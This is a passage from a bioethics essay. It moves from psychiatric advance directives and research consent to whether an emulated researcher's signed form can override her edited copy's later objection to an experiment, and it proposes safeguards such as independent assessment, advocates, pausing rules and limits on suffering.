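The case for overriding P's refusal depended on P himself benefiting, by his own standards. In much research the participant isn't expected to benefit. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *An Overview of the Issues*, a US report on research involving people with mental disorders, warns that patients with poor access to care may overestimate the benefits of joining a study. The study may be designed to investigate something unrelated to their needs. An earlier federal committee surveyed hundreds of ill people in trials, all of whom had capacity, and concluded that many were unaware of important facts about the research.

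Soft paternalism would justify treating P only if the treatment prevented more harm than it caused. Researchers test a drug because they do not yet know whether it does, so staff cannot claim to know that a trial will help P, even if it might. If the trial included a placebo group, staff might end up restraining P to give him a dummy injection.

The people enforcing the agreement would also have a stake in it. A clinician who detains P has no reason to keep him once he recovers, but a researcher has a reason to keep him until the final measurement. That reason grows stronger as the study goes on, because a later withdrawal wastes more work. The researcher may also have to judge whether P's refusal is a symptom. The Commission notes that patients easily become confused about the purpose of a study when their own doctor is also the researcher. A patient in that position may not know whether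 he is being asked to stay for his treatment or for the study.

English law treats research and treatment differently. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, staff may treat a person who lacks capacity despite his objections, within limits, if it is in his best interests. Section 33 forbids researchers to do anything to which he appears to object, unless they are protecting him from harm or relieving pain. If he indicates in any way that he wants to leave the research, they must withdraw him without delay. Clinical trials of medicines fall under separate regulations.

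J.S. is a harder case than most because he joined the programme for his own benefit. The lawyer's decision the first time still seems right. J.S. had agreed to take part, but that is not the same as asking staff to ignore a later refusal, and he had not yet seen what stopping Prolixin in the programme would do to him. His second request was much better informed. If he had then signed a waiver knowing that he would probably become psychotic and refuse, the waiver would have resembled P's directive in most respects.

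But staff would be causing the incapacity and then using it as their reason to disregard what he said. That puts a heavy responsibility on them, and stopping medication can be dangerous. A study at the University of California at Los Angeles took people off their medication, and a former participant's suicide well after the study had ended led to a federal investigation. Before considering force, the researchers would need to find out whether they could test the new drug alongside Prolixin, or reduce Prolixin more slowly.

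*Schizophrenia patients' and psychiatrists' perspectives on ethical aspects of symptom re-emergence* (2003) reports the views of 59 patients with schizophrenia and 70 psychiatrists on a very similar scenario, in which a man in a drug trial became seriously ill again during the period without medication. Of the patients, 63% thought staff should medicate him despite his objection, as did 52% of the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists had expected few patients to hold this view. Only 38% of patients would have let him leave the hospital. Respondents may well have meant that staff should treat his psychosis, so the answers don't clearly support holding him to the experiment. Both groups rated the study as moderately harmful and said they would be fairly unlikely to join one like it.

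These answers suggest that J.S. could make a more limited agreement. He could ask staff not to discharge him at his first refusal, to offer him the experimental drug again every day for a week, and to put him back on Prolixin if he still said no, by force if the ordinary law of compulsory treatment allowed it. They could then force on him only a drug that he knew and that had worked for him. He might still refuse every day for a week and go back on Prolixin with the movements in his legs, arms and tongue no better.

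## Could an uploaded researcher authorise an experiment over an edited version's objection?

J.S. had to become ill before he could take the drug he wanted, because the programme began by stopping his medication. A scientist who experimented on her own mind could face a similar problem if the change she was testing made her refuse to continue. An emulation, or upload, is a hypothetical computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Writers on this subject have imagined that researchers could alter an emulation precisely and also store an unaltered copy.

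### Emulations, saved states and edits

To upload a person, researchers would scan the brain to record the features and connections of its cells, then build a computer model that processes signals in the same way, as the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*. No human emulation exists in 2026. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) thought that the first might be decades away, if it ever came, though advances in AI could bring it sooner. They note that researchers had mapped the connections among about 25,000 neurons in a fruit fly's central brain by 2020, but had only recently begun to simulate a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, and that these simulations were imperfect and covered only a few kinds of behaviour.

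Operators could store and copy an emulation like other software. A saved state records an emulation at one moment, and operators can run the emulation again from that record. If they ran a saved state on a second computer while the original carried on, the two emulations would have the same memories up to that moment and separate lives afterwards. In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by emulations, Hanson (2016) expects that emulations could afford a new saved state at least every five minutes of their own time.

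An edited version is an emulation whose reasoning, memory, mood or values someone has deliberately altered. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that operators could mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most of these experiments to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive.

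Nobody knows whether an emulation would feel anything. The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *Replication Ethics* (2019) that consciousness might depend on what a brain is made of as well as on how it works. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that a human-like emulation would be conscious and have moral interests. They think it unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that its interests would be comparable to a person's. If emulations could not feel or want anything, a lab could ignore their objections without wronging anybody, but it can't assume that given these odds.

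### What writers on emulation say about consent

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, surveys the moral problems of developing the technology, including early failures. A flawed scan could produce the equivalent of a person with brain damage. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg considers the duty to care for such an emulation and whether its makers might store it while they tried to produce a better one. Gizmodo reports that the emulation might also be unable to express its wishes, so other people would have to decide whether to switch it off or keep it in storage. An edited version that objects presents almost the opposite problem, because she can state her wishes clearly but her colleagues have signed consent to override them.

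In the economy Hanson imagines, short-lived copies called "spurs" do most of the work. An emulation makes a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur knows it will retire or end when the day is over. Hanson predicts that emulations would think of this ending as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. In his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, he adds that copies could agree to the terms of their lives, including when they end, before anyone creates them. Presumably the original accepts the terms and the copy wakes up remembering that she did.

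Hanson's post replies to Shulman, who goes further. Shulman describes groups of copies who are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims and could consent to deletion after a limited time, before their values drifted apart. Experimenters could also try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest.

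Shulman and Hanson are mainly predicting what competition would favour. Shulman's scheme depends on copies who do not object to deletion, and Hanson expects some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully. These predictions don't establish what a lab may do to a copy who changes her mind.

Bradley and Saad are much more doubtful about consent. They imagine that in 2080 a company called OpenMind builds an emulation, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not an upload of any one person. To make her safe and useful, the company puts her through staged situations, and erases her memory and adjusts her mind whenever she chooses badly. This goes on for millions of years of her own time. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the process probably wrongs her, including deception, brainwashing and the destruction of copies. They then consider whether her consent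 could make it acceptable, and raise four difficulties:

- The process that shapes her consent has to start before she can give it.
- Consent should be informed, but the company has to deceive her to test her properly.
- Engineering someone's consent to harmful treatment that mainly benefits others is morally dubious, so the evidence that she really consents has to be stronger. Doctors already ask for more evidence from a person who offers a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having a routine procedure.
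- Her mind changes so drastically that her consent at one point does not show that she consents at another.

A researcher who had lived an ordinary life before anyone edited her would not face the difficulty about starting. She could also avoid deception if she knew the whole plan. The other two difficulties would still apply.

### A ten-day test

Suppose Ruth, a neuroscientist, lives as an emulation. She has designed an edit that should let a person concentrate on one task for hours, and she wants to be the first to try it. Her lab will strengthen the edit a little each day until it reaches full effect on day ten. In a signed form, Ruth tells her colleagues to carry on if the edited version asks them to stop, which it does on day three.

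The lab could have set up the test in three ways. It could have saved Ruth's state, edited her, and run the saved state in place of the edited version after day ten. It could have edited a separate copy while Ruth went on working. Or it could have edited Ruth permanently.

The table shows whether each arrangement meets the six conditions that support overriding P's refusal. The answers are inferences from the psychiatric literature on human patients, and no writer on emulation is committed to them.

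| Condition | Ruth restored afterwards | Separate copy | Permanent edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person exists before, during and after | Doubtful, because the Ruth who returns has lived none of the ten days | No, there are two people by day three | Probably, if the edit is small |
| The impairment causes the refusal | Depends on why she objects | Depends on why she objects | Depends on why she objects |
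| She has experienced the state before | No | No | No, unless she has tried it temporarily and remembers |
| She benefits, by her own standards | Hardly, since she ends on day ten | Hardly, since Ruth gets the result | Possibly |
| She can be expected to regain capacity | Ruth will, but the edited version will not | Only if the lab reverses the edit | Perhaps never |
| No gentler option would work | No, a shorter or weaker test might | No, Ruth could take the test herself | No, Ruth could try a temporary edit first |

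Restoring Ruth looks most like P's directive, because she comes back to herself at the end. But P comes home remembering the ward, while the restored Ruth remembers nothing after signing the form, and everything the edited version went through belongs to a stretch of life that has ended. This arrangement differs from the separate copy only in that the unedited Ruth runs after the ten days instead of during them. If a lab may not hold a copy to the form while Ruth works down the corridor, it is hard to see why switching Ruth off for ten days would make it acceptable.

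P learned from his earlier episodes, but restoration would prevent Ruth from doing the same. If the lab restored her after each of five tests, she would sign the sixth consent form remembering no more of the edit than when she signed the first. She could read the earlier edited versions' reports, which would be better evidence than an ordinary consent form because those versions had her memories and tastes until the test began. If all five had asked to stop on day three, she would have good reason not to sign again.

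Ruth could learn more if the lab reversed the edit at the end and left her memories alone. The same person would then be overridden and later judge whether her colleagues were right, as P does after an admission. *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies about waking conscious digital copies, proposes starting with a small part of the mind for a brief period and asking for wider approval only if that goes well. A one-day edit at a tenth of the strength, with her memories kept, would give Ruth some of the experience she lacks.

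The condition about benefit is also hard to meet. P's directive protects what he will need when he recovers. The edited version's refusal on day three doesn't threaten anything Ruth will come back to, and her colleagues want to continue in order to collect the data.

A permanent edit could benefit Ruth, because she might want better concentration for herself. Capable adults may choose lasting changes to their bodies, and there is no obvious reason why she could not choose one to her mind. But it would be hard to find anyone to judge the result, because the only Ruth left to ask would be the edited one, and the edit may have produced her approval.

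Bradley and Saad discuss a similar worry using Schwitzgebel and Garza's example of Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers gave it an overwhelming desire to plunge into the sun for science, which it does joyfully. Bradley and Saad doubt that the makers' choice is innocent, partly because such a being may get no chance to reflect on its values and revise them. Ruth, unlike Sun Probe, chose her own edit. But if it removed her ability to object, her later reports of contentment would be poor evidence that her colleagues had been right to ignore her on day three.

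### The copy remembers signing

The separate copy seems the clearest case against Ruth's form, since the copy has to go through the other seven days while Ruth gets the result. But Ruth can reasonably reply that the copy cannot complain that a stranger signed for her. The copy remembers reading the form, arguing with a colleague about whether ten days was long enough, and wanting to know the answer. She may still share all of Ruth's reasons.

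When the copy starts running, she and Ruth are equally psychologically continuous with the woman who signed. On Parfit's account, one person can't be identical to two successors, so strictly neither of them is the signer, but both have all the connections he thought mattered more than identity. Shulman reports that many people who have considered the question agree with Parfit.

The question is still open. Kent compares it to fatherhood. Before anyone knew about DNA, people in some societies might reasonably have thought that being a child's father meant only accepting the role and having others accept it. Genetics then revealed a further fact that many people care about. Kent suggests that a science of consciousness might do the same for identity, and might imply that a person can have only one successor even when two are functionally identical. If Ruth were that successor, the copy would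 be a new person who had never signed the form, though she would seem to remember signing it.

Experts disagree too. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 22 people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them. Respondents thought emulation was the method of revival most likely to arrive first, but were divided over whether it would really bring anyone back. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. The question did not cover two copies living side by side.

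If the copy does count as Ruth in every way that matters, Ruth can argue that she gambled with her own future. Suppose the woman who goes on working gains 12 points from the result and the edited copy loses 10 from the test. If Ruth, before the copying, thinks she is equally likely to end up in either position, her expected gain is half of 12 minus half of 10, or 1 point. Two climbers make a similar gamble when they draw lots to decide which of them will test a doubtful rope.

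The climber who loses the draw can still refuse to step off the ledge. Her friend might be angry, perhaps rightly, but must not push her. The copy's memories show that she is as bound by the form as Ruth would have been if she had taken the test herself, but no more bound. Everyone who leaves a study remembers agreeing to join it, and people keep the right to leave because their view of the study may change once they are in it. Ruth's reply therefore answers the objection that a stranger gave the consent, but the copy still has the ordinary right to withdraw.

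Ruth signed the form before she and the copy separated, so both can claim the signature. But if her colleagues phone her on day three and she tells them to carry on, she speaks only for herself. She will get the result and feel none of the effects, so she has a stronger interest in continuing than most researchers have. Her answer may help to explain what the form meant, but she has no authority to consent again for the copy.

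In discussing Emma, Bradley and Saad argue that a benefit to one person cannot repair a wrong to another, as a thief cannot make amends by giving a generous present to a stranger. A good life for Ruth, or for later copies of her, would therefore not compensate this copy. They also claim that OpenMind acts wrongly when it creates instances of Emma purely to test them, even if those instances want above all to serve that purpose. If so, the lab had already done wrong before anyone objected. The claim fits a copy whom the lab makes for the test and deletes on day ten, but it may be too strong for Ruth's copy, whom the lab could leave to live as she liked afterwards.

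Hanson's spurs give little support for letting Ruth bind her edited copy, because a spur is unedited. An emulation who agrees that her copy will do an hour's paperwork and then end is predicting the choices of someone with the same mind, and she has probably done such work herself. Ruth is predicting the choices of someone whose attention will work differently, and attention affects how a person weighs things. A spur might also beg for another hour when the time came. She probably wouldn't, but that doesn't give anyone the right to ignore her if she did.

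### Why she objects

The edited version's reasons matter in all three arrangements. Suppose that on day three her reasoning is damaged. She can repeat that the test ends on day ten, but her attention goes straight back to the hum of a fan, which she says proves that the lab will never let her out. Like P when he is manic, she can hold the information in mind but cannot use it. Shulman expects most edits to impair the emulation, so this is a real possibility.

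Even if the edited version lacks capacity, so that a capacity-sensitive directive would apply, the psychiatric argument does not support carrying on. When staff override P, they treat the condition that took away his capacity, whereas Ruth's colleagues would be keeping the edited version in the condition that took away hers and making it worse each day. Soft paternalism would let them protect her, and they would do that by no longer strengthening the edit.

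She might instead have learned something that Ruth did not know. Perhaps the edit works on unpleasant things as well as useful ones, so that she can't turn away from a headache or an embarrassing memory until it has run its course. Or she might point out that the first two days' results already answer the question. P's earlier choice deserves weight partly because P, when well, knows what mania has done to him. In Ruth's test, the edited version knows more than Ruth did when she signed, so Ruth's colleagues have no good reason to prefer the less informed choice.

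The saved state could help Ruth's colleagues check this. Hanson suggests that archived copies could help a court by clarifying what someone knew and intended. The colleagues could run the saved state and tell her what the edited version had reported, though this would mean starting up another Ruth. If she said she would never have signed, the form would have lost its basis. If she said she would sign again, that would settle less, because she would still have only a description of what the edited version had felt.

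The hardest objections come from changed values. Suppose the edited version understands the plan, remembers why she wanted the test and agrees that the result would be useful, but no longer cares much about it. She has spent three days listening to one string quartet and wants to continue. She would pass a capacity assessment, so only a capacity-insensitive directive could override her.

A defender of the form could argue from authenticity that Ruth's commitment to science makes her who she is, whereas her love of the quartet came from a setting that the lab changed. But the form would fail the test in *Binding the Self*, because the edited Ruth no longer holds the values it expresses. The second argument seems stronger here. P's old values return within weeks, and he has to live with what happened in the meantime. But Ruth's old values may never return if the edit is permanent. If the lab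 edits a copy or restores Ruth, her old values will belong to someone who does not have to live through the remaining days.

People also still have interests after an event they didn't choose, such as a stroke, changes their values. The lab caused this change, which seems a reason for it to take more care of the edited version, not to discount what she wants.

Her colleagues may not be able to tell which kind of objection she is making. An edit that strengthens concentration could make her fixate on one worry, and she might argue for it fluently. But all three explanations favour ending the test, though they differ on how far her colleagues should follow her wishes about what happens next.

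### What stopping would do to her

An ordinary participant who leaves a study goes home, but if the lab ends Ruth's test by running the saved state, Ruth resumes her life from the moment of signing and the edited version ends. If the edited version says "stop" on day three, the word could mean at least four things.

| What the lab does | What happens to the edited version |
|---|---|
| Ends the tests and leaves the edit at its present strength | She goes on living, partly edited |
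| Pauses her and stores her state | She experiences nothing until somebody runs her again, which may be never |
| Reverses the edit and keeps her memories | She goes on living with her old attention and remembers the test |
| Runs the saved state in her place | She ends, and Ruth resumes without any memory of the test |

How bad the last of these is depends on which view of identity is correct. Shulman notes that, on views that emphasise psychological similarity, replacing an emulation with a copy made the night before might be no worse than waking up after a drunken evening with no memory of it. Three days is not much longer, but the edited version might have made a friend in that time or come to love the quartet, and those attachments would be lost too. The loss would grow the longer she ran, and after five years the comparison would no longer be plausible. On a narrower view of identity,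 ending her could be killing her even on day three.

The edited version may well expect the lab to answer any request to stop by ending her and running the saved state. If so, she has a strong reason to keep quiet so that she gets the remaining seven days, and her colleagues could not treat her silence as a sign that she was willing. She can object freely only if she knows that objecting will not end her.

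Bradley and Saad are sceptical of storing the edited version as a compromise in Emma's case. They doubt that anyone could find a reasonable rule for when to make backups, and they see no way to guarantee that the backups are never destroyed. They also think that backups reduce the risk of wrongly destroying someone only by increasing the risk of wrongly creating someone. Koene (2025), in a roadmap for emulation, counts discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical problems that developers will face. Even if a lab never decides to discard the edited version, it might leave her in storage for good.

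Cost is a weak excuse for ending the edited version after the experiment, at least if Hanson is right that a retired emulation running at a slow speed would cost very little. According to the essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, researchers should either manage the subject gracefully at the end of an experiment or continue its virtual life appropriately, though only the second option would be much comfort to the edited version.

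A permanent edit raises a different problem, because a half-finished change might be worse than either a complete one or none. A surgeon whose patient panics under local anaesthetic may have to close the wound before letting him get up. Ruth's colleagues could likewise continue for an hour or a day if they needed to bring her to a safe stopping point. That would protect her, but it would not justify going on to day ten for the data.

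Ruth could instead have signed a form telling her colleagues to reverse the edit and keep her memories if she lost the capacity to decide, even if she objected at the time. That form would be much closer to P's directive, because one person would exist throughout, the damage would be causing her refusal, she would benefit from the reversal, and she could expect to be able to judge it afterwards. She would still have no experience of the edit the first time. By inference from the psychiatric case, though, this form has far better support than the one she signed, provided the lab can reverse the edit without replacing her.

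It would not apply to an edited version who could still decide and who preferred the quartet. Her colleagues would have no more right to change her back than to strengthen the edit. If they had promised Ruth that she would return, they could also run the saved state and keep both women running, though the two would then have to settle who kept the job and savings and who stayed with the husband.

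## What safeguards would an authorisation to override an edited version need?

The psychiatric case does not support keeping Ruth's edited version in the test until day ten for the sake of the data. A form could still authorise smaller things over her objection, such as an hour's work to reach a safe stopping point, or reversing the edit if she can no longer decide. Even these would give her colleagues power over someone who is refusing. P's directive has safeguards against the same danger. Some would protect an edited emulation just as well, others would fail, and a lab could add a few that no hospital has.

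### The psychiatric safeguards

An independent assessor can check Ruth's capacity when she signs, as for P. If anyone later doubted her capacity that day, the lab could run the state it saved then and assess her again, whereas Jessica's clinicians had only the file. But this would start up another Ruth, so it would be better to check a recording of the first assessment.

P's list of the warning signs that prompt staff to step in is harder to copy. He wrote it after about twenty admissions, but Ruth has never lived with the edit, so she can't describe how she sounds when it has damaged her judgement. She can list the events that should make her colleagues end the test: a request to stop, a failed capacity assessment, distress above a set level, or enough data to answer the question.

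A time limit carries over if it is measured in the edited version's subjective time. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that subjective time is proportional to the speed of the computation. If the lab ran her a hundred times faster than a human brain, she would experience ten calendar days as nearly three years.

P's trusted person is usually someone close who knows what he is like when well. Ruth's husband knows her that well, but he may want her back as she was before the edit, and the edited version needs someone who doesn't want that. The form should give her an advocate who represents nobody else and whom she can replace.

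Independent review would need an institution that doesn't yet exist. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a counterpart to child protection services, because people could secretly mistreat a digital mind on a private computer. They also imagine a digital inspector that searches the computer, reports whether it found a crime and then deletes its memories of the search. If the inspector changed its mind about forgetting, Ruth's problem would arise again. Chomanski, a philosopher who writes about the vulnerability of emulated minds, also treats protecting them as largely a matter of institutional design. For one lab, an outside ethics panel with the power to stop the test might be enough, provided the edited version can contact it without going through her colleagues.

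If the lab restores Ruth from the saved state, discussing the test with her afterwards will not work, because she will remember none of it. Somebody would have to interview the edited version before the lab changed anything, and record her answers in her own words.

### Testing whether she can still decide

Assessors compare P with his own account of what he values when well. It would be unfair to compare the edited version with Ruth in the same way. The lab changed the edited version's attention on purpose, and an assessor might mistake this intended change for a symptom. The test should cover only her ability to understand what the remaining days involve and what would happen if she left, keep that information in mind, apply it to herself and state a choice.

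Ruth, the lab and the panel should set the questions, the time allowed and the pass mark before the edit. If her colleagues wrote the test on day three, they would already know that she wanted to stop and that she spent her evenings on one string quartet. They could write a question that made the quartet look like an inability to weigh things, and a friend of hers could write one that nobody would fail. Setting the test early also lets Ruth try it before the edit, which would expose bad questions. If the edit leaves her unable to turn away from a subject, she could spend the whole hour on the first answer, so the rules should allow breaks and a second attempt.

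Whoever marks the test should have no stake in the result. Ruth wants to know whether her idea works, and her colleagues want the data. A better assessor would be an outsider who earns the same fee either way and hasn't seen the lab's interim results.

The assessor should test the edited version's capacity every day, whatever she says about continuing. If the lab called for a test only when she objected, she would have to prove her capacity only if she wanted to leave. But if she has lost capacity, her agreement to continue isn't consent.

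She chooses what happens next if she passes the test. If she fails, her colleagues may act to protect her, but they may not put her back in the experiment, because that would worsen the condition that took away her say.

### Pausing

A slow court procedure can make a directive useless, because a hospital can't halt an episode of mania while a judge reads the papers. But Ruth's lab can stop strengthening the edit at the first objection, or pause the edited version, so she won't get worse while the panel meets.

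Pausing her may be a fairly mild intervention. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) ask whether the law could require an off-switch for dangerous AI systems that had rights as persons. They conclude that US law would allow one if the operator stored the system's state and someone reviewed the suspension periodically. They compare suspension most closely to quarantine, involuntary commitment and pre-trial detention, and think permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. They also point out that digital systems typically run in clock cycles, so a suspension is only a longer gap than usual. To avoid the dispute over identity, they assume only that the system resumes on the same machine.

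But quarantine and detention protect other people, and the edited version threatens nobody. The lab can justify pausing her only for as long as the panel needs to decide, and she keeps her claim to run again. She can't press that claim while paused, and storing her costs little, so a pause meant for one afternoon could become permanent without anyone having decided on it. A writer for BioEdge, a bioethics news site, has asked whether emulations could demand to run from time to time. Ruth's form needs to go further and set a date, a few days away at most, on which the lab must run the edited version again if the panel hasn't ruled. Ruth should also set aside the money for this before the test.

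The edited version asked her colleagues to stop the test, but she may not want to be paused. If she suspects that they won't wake her, she would want to stay conscious. Unless she is in severe distress, the lab should keep the edit at its current strength and pause her only if she agrees.

Even on a less cautious view, the lab should at least save the edited version's state as well as Ruth's. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that deleting an emulation seems at worst like property damage if other copies exist, because the owner can restore it from a backup. But Ruth's saved state lacks the last three days, so it is not a backup of the edited version. Aaronson thinks deleting the last copy should count as murder because it deprives society of a unique store of knowledge and experience, and the edited version has experiences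 that nobody else has had.

### Asking the unedited Ruth

Doctors already have a limited version of this option in deep brain stimulation, which passes a current through electrodes in the brain, most often to relieve Parkinson's disease. The stimulation can change a patient's mood and judgement, and switching it off reverses most of these effects within hours.

The Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described one such patient in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Stimulation had made the 62-year-old man manic, deep in debt and unable to make decisions. Adjusting it restored his judgement but left him bedridden, and no setting gave him both judgement and movement. While the stimulation was off, his doctors asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it on and live on a psychiatric ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

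His position is closer to P's than to Ruth's. He had experienced both states, was able to decide in only one of them, and would live with the result himself. Philosophers still disagree about what his choice expressed. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, notes that Kraemer discusses the case in terms of authenticity and Glannon in terms of autonomy.

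Ruth's edited version may be able to decide perfectly well and simply decide differently. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, consider patients who have capacity with the stimulator on and with it off, but choose different treatments. They suggest five ways to proceed:

- follow the choice made in the patient's usual state;
- follow the latest choice;
- follow the earliest choice;
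- show the patient in each state the reasons they gave in the other;
- change the treatments on offer until the patient makes the same choice in both states.

They do not favour either side. They argue that even after hearing both sets of reasons, the patient has no neutral point of view from which to judge them, because the current is always either on or off.

A lab could improve on their fourth method, in which a patient has to switch between states, wait for the effects to wear off, and answer the second time with a memory of the first. The lab could run Ruth's saved state alongside the edited version and let the two talk. The unedited Ruth would know the facts and have no experience of the edit to influence her view. She still wouldn't be neutral, because she designed the edit, wants the result, and won't live through any of the seven remaining days.

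Her answer should count for more if she says stop than if she says carry on, because stopping would mean giving up something she wants. She is a poor adviser on what should happen to the edited version afterwards, since the two may be competing for the same job and husband.

The unedited Ruth also depends on whoever briefs her. Meier and D'Sa want clinicians to record the patient's reasons word for word, and the edited version should likewise explain her reasons in her own words, without a summary from the lab. The unedited Ruth has a claim to go on running after the conversation too, so a lab shouldn't start her up to ask a question unless it is prepared to keep her running.

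The fifth method may be the most useful. The two women could look for a test that both would accept, perhaps at a tenth of the strength and without erasing the edited version's memories. Meier and D'Sa warn that a clinician who keeps adjusting the options may leave the patient with only one real plan. The edited version would need to be able to leave at any time.

### DataPacRat's instrument

*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a story by the pseudonymous online writer DataPacRat, sets out terms for running an uploaded person. In 2040, when the story is set, LoadBear, who was frozen after his death, runs as more than 2,000 copies, and anyone may start another under his instrument, a kind of contract. To edit a running copy, the operator must first get that copy's permission or have a recognised third party verify that the edit is necessary under the legal principles on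 when editing a mind without its consent is the least bad option.

The instrument gets several things right. Permission must come from the mind that will undergo the edit. Each copy of LoadBear must have uncensored contact with at least one outside body from a list that includes the government of Canada and a network of his other copies. Returning a copy to an earlier saved state counts as much the same as deleting him, and needs his consent. An operator who no longer wants him should pause and store him rather than delete him. If offered an irreversible upgrade, he will probably accept only if he can branch into two copies, one with the upgrade and one without.

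But Ruth's lab does have permission beforehand. The instrument doesn't cover a copy who agrees to an edit, undergoes it and then wants it to stop. The closest clause forbids an operator to get LoadBear drunk, have him agree to something and hold him to it when he is sober. Ruth's case is the reverse, since she agreed while sober and her colleagues want to hold her to it in the altered state. The rule on saved states has the same gap, because "prior consent" could mean consent that LoadBear gave before the edit.

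DataPacRat also does not specify who recognises the third party or what the edit must be necessary for. If it could be necessary for the success of an experiment, the clause would let Ruth's lab go on to day ten. The clause would protect her only if the edit had to be necessary for her own sake.

LoadBear enforces his terms mainly by withholding cooperation from operators who treat him badly. That works on an employer who needs his labour, but less well on an experimenter who wants to observe his reactions. In the story, a human trafficking ring tries to edit copies of him so that they can't report its crimes, and twenty damaged copies survive the police raids.

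### What no form should authorise

Some limits should hold whatever Ruth writes, and the clearest is a limit on severe suffering. Sandberg told Live Science that a suffering emulation is as bad as a suffering human, and LoadBear's terms prohibit torture. Bostrom and Shulman advise against creating minds that will probably be miserable, even if those minds would be glad to exist, partly because their makers could have designed them to be glad.

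The lab can't rely on the edited version to complain, because the edit may have removed her ability to. Bradley and Saad consider monitoring an emulation for brain states that accompany pain in humans. They doubt this would be reliable in a mind far outside the normal human range, and they note that a company has more incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering than the suffering itself. The signs should be easier to read after a small edit to an ordinary human mind, which is another reason to strengthen the edit in small steps. The company's incentive is a reason to have an outsider watch the monitor.

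The form also can't cover a risk that the lab knew about and left out. A risk that nobody knew about is harder to deal with. Ruth could write that she accepts unforeseen effects, and people who join the first trial of a drug accept something similar. But her acceptance was a reason to start without knowing what the effects would be. Once the edited version discovers on day two that she can't turn away from a headache, the uncertainty Ruth accepted is gone, and somebody who knows about the effect should decide whether to continue.

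An objection from an edited version who still has the capacity to decide should always end the experiment. A waiver can therefore cover little more than an orderly stop. Ruth can authorise the time needed to bring a half-finished change to a safe point, up to a maximum stated in the form, such as one day of the edited version's own time. She can also authorise a reversal if the edited version loses capacity. If the edit made the edited version dangerous to other people, the lab could restrain her whether or not Ruth had signed anything.

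Ruth could fairly complain that these limits restrict her freedom too. They stop her from binding her own future if she takes a permanent edit herself, and some experiments that need all ten days will fail because she leaves on day three. Researchers who work with human volunteers already bear the loss from dropouts, and they recruit extra people to allow for it.

### Day three

Suppose the lab plans to run Ruth's saved state after day ten. On the morning of day three, the edited version asks her colleagues to stop. They hold the edit at its current strength, and her advocate joins her. The advocate tells her that the lab won't end her for objecting, and asks whether she is in pain and whether she would like a pause until the assessor arrives. That afternoon the assessor gives her the test that Ruth and the panel approved before the edit.

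| What the assessor finds | What happens next |
|---|---|
| She can decide, and objects because of an effect Ruth didn't know about | The experiment ends. She chooses whether to keep the edit, reverse it or accept a pause |
| She can decide, and would rather listen to the quartet | The same. Her colleagues may not change her back |
| She can't decide | The experiment ends. The panel considers reversing the edit with her memories kept |
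| The result is unclear | The experiment ends. The edit stays as it is, if that is safe, and the assessor tests her again the next day |

If the edited version can't decide, the form doesn't help the panel, because Ruth told her colleagues only to carry on. The panel might then have good reason to run the saved state and ask Ruth whether she would want the edit reversed. Ruth's wish for data matters less here because the question is about the edited version's care. If the edited version is suffering badly, the lab should relieve her before asking Ruth.

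The lab does not run the saved state in place of the edited version in any of these cases. It still owes Ruth the return it promised her, so it may have to keep both women running. The lab has three days of data. If it wants the other seven and the edited version can decide, it can offer her a weaker edit, which she can also refuse.
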